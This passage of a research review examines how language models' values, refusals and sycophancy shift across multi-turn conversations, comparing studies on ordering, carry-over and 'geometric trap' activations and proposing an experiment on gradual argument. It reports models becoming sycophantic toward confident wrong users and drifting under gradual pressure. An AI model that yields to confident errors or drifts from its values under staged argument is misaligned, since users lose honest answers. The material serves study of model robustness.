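| Llama 3.2 | 0.48 | 1.44 | +0.07 | −0.62 |
| Mistral | 0.72 | 1.43 | −0.58 | −0.54 |

The two-step version produced larger shifts in all four models, but this measure counts movement in either direction. Three of the models ended with almost the same average rating in both versions. The fourth, Llama 3.2, moved in the opposite direction to the argument when the argument came with the question, from −0.31 to +0.07. Arguments in favour of the statements also showed no consistent difference between the versions. The models' own first answers did little to stop them from shifting, which is slight evidence against the consistency account. But the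 experiment has only two turns, so it doesn't test effects that build up over a longer conversation.

*Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) reports a clearer advantage for conversation. All but one of the models accepted a counterargument more often when a user sent it in reply to their answer than when they compared the two positions as a neutral judge. The two conditions differ in the model's role as well as in how the arguments are arranged, because no one contradicts the model when it acts as a judge.

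Order can decide a contested question. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), reversing the order in which models read the two sides of a legal dispute changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the models. In almost all cases, this was much more than the variation when models read no arguments. However, swapping the order of two opposing sides is different from one side building up its case.

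### Whether early or late text counts for more

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) describes what happens inside a model when the examples in its prompt are reordered without changing their wording. Reordering twelve examples left the average result unchanged but shifted the results for half of the individual prompts by more than one nat, enough to multiply or divide the odds of an answer by 2.7. The attention heads that read the examples give more weight to later ones, and other heads, called brakes, cancel this preference. With 24 brakes disabled, the model preferred whichever label came last.

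Results from other studies conflict on whether earlier or later material in the context has more effect. In *SMMILE* (2025), a set of medical problems with images, models were biased towards the last example. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) placed one piece of evidence at four points among neutral filler, and in four of the model versions tested, the evidence had more effect when it came first. In *Lost-in-the-Later* (2025), models drew more on the early part of a text only 50 sentences long, and shuffling the sentences barely changed this.

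Order can also have a lasting effect. In *Elicitation Matters* (2026), models given the same data points in different sequences could end up with different estimates, whereas a standard statistical method always reached the same one. In *Large Language Newsvendor* (2025), models deciding how much stock to order behaved differently later depending on whether they had started with a high-profit or a low-profit product. The order of a model's history can therefore matter as well as its contents, but none of these studies arranged the material from mild to extreme.

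*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested a setting closer to a conversation. Twelve models gave yes-or-no verdicts on code, forum comments and meals, either in a fresh conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier verdicts. A follow-up with two small models placed five one-sided verdicts at the start of a 50-turn conversation, at the end, or spread throughout. These arrangements shifted the answers by 36, 39 and 38 percentage points, so placement made no detectable difference.

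In the main experiment, five earlier verdicts also had about as much effect as fifty. Temkit concludes that gradual Bayesian updating does not fit the data, which would be a problem for the persona account. However, one of the two models in a closer follow-up, Llama 3.2 3B, kept moving between 5 and 50 turns. A model that updates gradually but starts near its tipping point would also level off early.

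The direction of these shifts is unclear. By Temkit's formula, the negative scores after a run of "no" verdicts mean that models became less likely to say no, but the text describes them as more likely. When Temkit measured word probabilities directly, runs of either kind made "yes" more likely. This problem doesn't affect the result about placement, which depends only on the three scores being similar. But the study is poor evidence that models copy their own past verdicts.

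### How one reply carries over to the next

Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, studied the replies themselves. They ran 100 conversations of 20 turns for each pairing of three open models (Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Llama 3.1 8B) with six sets of questions. Two sets used trivia to test for false answers, two used harmful requests to test for refusal, and two tested for sycophancy, which here meant either agreeing with a confident user who was wrong or failing to confirm the answer of an unsure user who was right.

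In the coherent condition, the researchers ordered the questions so that each resembled the one before it, and in the mixed-topic condition they shuffled them. They fixed the questions in advance, so the simulated user never responded to what the model said. A program labelled each reply by looking for typical phrases, and a manual check of 900 replies found errors in 6.5% of the labels.

They then measured carry-over with the sum

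T = P(present | present) + P(absent | absent)

where the first term is the chance that a behaviour appears right after a reply that showed it, and the second is the chance that it stays absent after a reply that didn't. If the previous reply makes no difference, T is exactly 1. On one set of harmful requests, models refused 89% of the time after a refusal and 30% of the time after any other reply. T is then 0.89 + 0.70 = 1.59, and the excess over 1 is the 59-point difference between the two rates.

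The table gives T for both conditions, averaged over the three models. It also gives T for a third test, run only on Llama 3.1 8B, in which the researchers compared replies to the same question after different previous replies. Each value for that test is the sum of the two percentages they report.

| Question set | Coherent topics | Mixed topics | Same question (Llama only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers, Natural Questions | 1.13 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
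| False answers, TriviaQA | 1.12 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 1.57 | 1.09 | 1.17 |
| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 1.59 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Sycophancy, user right but unsure | 1.33 | 1.12 | 1.20 |
| Sycophancy, user wrong but confident | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.13 |

Simhi and colleagues conclude that a model's history makes it more likely to repeat itself, and that changing the subject stops this effect. Much of the first column could have a simpler explanation. Neighbouring questions in the coherent condition resemble each other, so even a model with no memory would tend to refuse two in a row about weapons and then answer two in a row about medicine. Shuffling the questions removes that resemblance along with the coherence.

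The same-question test removes most of this problem, and average carry-over falls from 1.31 to 1.10, though some of that fall may come from testing a single model. Carry-over nearly disappears for refusal on Do-Not-Answer and falls least for sycophancy, which is closer to a value shift than refusal is. The previous question still changes along with the previous reply in this test, so the effect may not come from the model's own words.

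GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 gave values from 0.99 to 1.40 on the trivia and sycophancy sets. The researchers left out refusal for these two because the companies' filters would interfere.

If each reply depended only on the one before it, a reply's influence would be multiplied by T − 1 at every turn. For Llama with an unsure user, T − 1 was 0.20, which would leave less than 1% of the influence after three turns. Simhi and colleagues found that replies two and three turns back still had some effect, so the real decline is slower. But the model's verdict on the scarf would probably matter at the sixth turn mainly because it had helped to produce the verdict on the party.

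### The geometric trap

The researchers also offer a geometric explanation. They recorded activations about 85% of the way through each model's layers at the first word of every answer, and averaged them separately for answers that did and didn't show a behaviour. The angle between the two averages was 34 to 67 degrees for refusal, 15 to 28 for sycophancy and 6 to 14 for false answers. Across the 18 pairings of model and question set, wider angles went with higher values of T (correlation 0.78).

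On this account, the activations of a model that has been complying must rotate through a large angle before it starts refusing, and they tend to stop partway. When a model did switch, its activations covered 77% of the angle on average. Simhi and colleagues call this a *geometric trap*.

Two of the researchers' own results weaken the idea. With mixed topics, the angles stayed about the same but carry-over nearly disappeared, so a wide angle alone does not hold a model in place. The switches were also almost complete (94%) on SORRY-Bench, where carry-over was strong, but only about half complete on TriviaQA, where it was weak. If the trap worked by stopping the rotation, the pattern should be the opposite. The researchers acknowledge that the correlation does not establish a cause and that their results on rotation are mixed.

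### The latest message and the turns behind it

Carry-over seems to conflict with the finding by Lu and colleagues that a model's position on the Assistant Axis depends mainly on the latest user message. Much of the conflict disappears once the position is written as

position = f(latest message) + g(earlier turns)

In Lu and colleagues' conversations, each user message already reflected the earlier turns, so a prediction based on the message alone includes part of g. The opposite error occurs in Simhi and colleagues' coherent conversations, where the previous reply contains information about the current question, so T includes part of f. Each study probably overstates the influence of what it measured.

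The same-question test is the fairest way to compare the two studies. With the latest message fixed, the earlier turns had a small but nonzero effect, as one would expect if both studies were roughly right. In both, the most recent exchange matters most. A full answer would require measuring the effect on the axis itself when the same final message follows several different histories.

This would make gradual pressure less important than people usually assume, because the earlier messages would do little to change how the model responds to a given last message.

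### Six tests of the four accounts

Each cell in the table gives an account's prediction and, in brackets, how the evidence compares with it. Evidence that concerns only refusals or manner counts for less, because the accounts are supposed to explain changes in values.

| Test | Persona | Dilution | Training-gap | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add neutral padding | No shift (mixed: refusals rose in one model and fell in another) | System prompt loses force (mixed, same results) | More harmful requests succeed (mixed, same results) | No shift (mixed, same results) |
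| Remove the system prompt | Drift continues (fits) | No drift (does not fit) | Long conversations still fail (fits) | Shift continues (no direct test) |
| Credit the model's replies to another writer | Smaller shift (fits Gemini 3.1 Pro, not three other models) | No change (fits long replies, not one-letter answers) | No change (fits long replies) | Smaller shift (fits one-letter answers, not long replies) |
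| Shuffle the order | No change if replies are fixed (fits lists of examples on average; no test on values) | Little change (no test on values) | Fewer failures, because the blunt request comes sooner (no test) | Smaller shift, because small concessions must come first (no test) |
| Train on long conversations | Helps if it strengthens the assistant persona (training helps, cause unclear) | Helps little (does not fit) | Helps most (fits) | Helps little (does not fit) |
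| Check unrelated values | They shift too (fits Gemini 3.1 Pro, not three other models) | Only what the system prompt governed shifts (no direct test) | No spread (does not fit Gemini 3.1 Pro) | Only related questions shift (does not fit Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

Tests that remove the system prompt provide the strongest evidence against any single account. They count against dilution as the cause, although dilution could still speed up a shift that has another cause. The evidence on training is limited because developers have tested it on dangerous requests, and a model could learn to recognize those without becoming any firmer about lying to a friend.

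In Temkit's study, padding the conversation with fifty turns of plain factual questions, such as what the capital of France is, moved GPT-4.1 Nano's verdicts by 5 points, which could be chance. A balanced run of earlier verdicts moved them by 30 points. For Llama 3.2 3B, the shifts were 18 and 45 points. Length alone had some effect on the smaller model, but a history of judging had a much larger one.

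The persona and consistency accounts make nearly the same predictions when the model writes its own replies, because both imply that one rejection makes the next more likely. If a researcher fixes the replies in advance, the persona account in its pure form predicts that the order of the steps doesn't matter, while the consistency account still requires the small steps to come before the large one.

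### An experiment that would separate them

*MillStone* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) is a good starting point for a new experiment. Triedman and Shmatikov collected human-written arguments on both sides of 107 contentious issues in the United States, asked nine models for a position in neutrally worded prompts, and randomised the order of the arguments. When they asked without giving any arguments, the model already favoured one side at least 95% of the time in 38.6% of the combinations of model and issue. A new experiment should mostly use issues on which the model doesn't strongly favour either side at first, so that its position can move either way.

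For each of 60 moral or political claims, the researchers would write three statements that move from a mild case to the general claim, as with the scarf, the party and lying for a friend's own good. Independent raters would confirm the order. Each statement has to make sense alone, because shuffling can impair a model by itself. In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025), a model became worse at ranking the arguments in a debate when researchers rearranged them, even though each argument still replied to the same arguments as before.

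The experiment would then cross four factors:

| Factor | Versions |
|---|---|
| Delivery | All in one message; separate turns with fixed neutral acknowledgements; separate turns with the model's own replies; the same replies credited to another chatbot |
| Order | Rising; shuffled |
| System prompt | None; an instruction to be frank and not to encourage deceit |
| Padding | None; a long neutral text before the first statement |

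This makes 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 versions of each conversation. The control is the blunt general claim in a single message, with and without the system prompt and the padding. Comparing the step-by-step versions with the control shows the effect of the whole lead-up, and comparing them with the version that puts all three statements in one message shows the effect of splitting them into steps.

The outcome should not be whether the model agrees with the user at the end. In 480 debates between models, *To Manipulate or Not* (2026) reports that the position a model took in the debate exactly matched the rating it gave when asked separately in only about a third of turns. The researchers should instead ask a neutral question about the claim in a discarded copy of the conversation. Half of the questions should state the claim in reverse, so that a general habit of saying yes cancels out. If S is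 the value shift that these questions measure, the effect of gradualness itself is

G = S(separate turns) − S(same statements in one message)

Researchers need to count refusals separately from neutral opinions. Triedman and Shmatikov found that Claude Opus 4 refused to take a position on abortion in 37.8% of cases and on gun control in 83.3%, and that any arguments in the context, even balanced ones, sharply lowered its refusal rate. Scoring a refusal as a neutral opinion would make a model that had only started answering appear to have changed its mind.

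Further neutral questions would cover unrelated values, such as fairness at work, and one would offer a choice of actions. The accounts then predict different patterns:

- On the persona account, G is positive when the model writes its own replies, shrinks when another chatbot gets the credit, and comes with shifts on unrelated values.
- On the consistency account, G also depends on the model's own replies, but shuffling reduces it and unrelated values stay put.
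- On the dilution account, padding increases the shift when there is a system prompt and makes no difference when there isn't one.
- On the training-gap account, G is close to zero for opinions, because the model has nothing to refuse. A parallel set of requests that models normally decline would show a positive G.

With 20 runs of each version, the crossed design needs 60 × 32 × 20 = 38,400 conversations per model. Adding claims would be more useful than adding runs. Temkit's 8,387 measurements contained only about as much information as 870 independent ones, because they reused the same 63 items.

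It would also help to ask the neutral question after every turn. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) studied people talking with a model and found that both sides changed stance less often as the conversation went on. If most of S appeared after the first statement, it would be wrong to describe the process as a slow build-up. If G were close to zero in every version, the advantage of gradual pressure would come from the extra arguments and attempts it allows, and a single message containing the scarf, the party and the general claim would work just as well.
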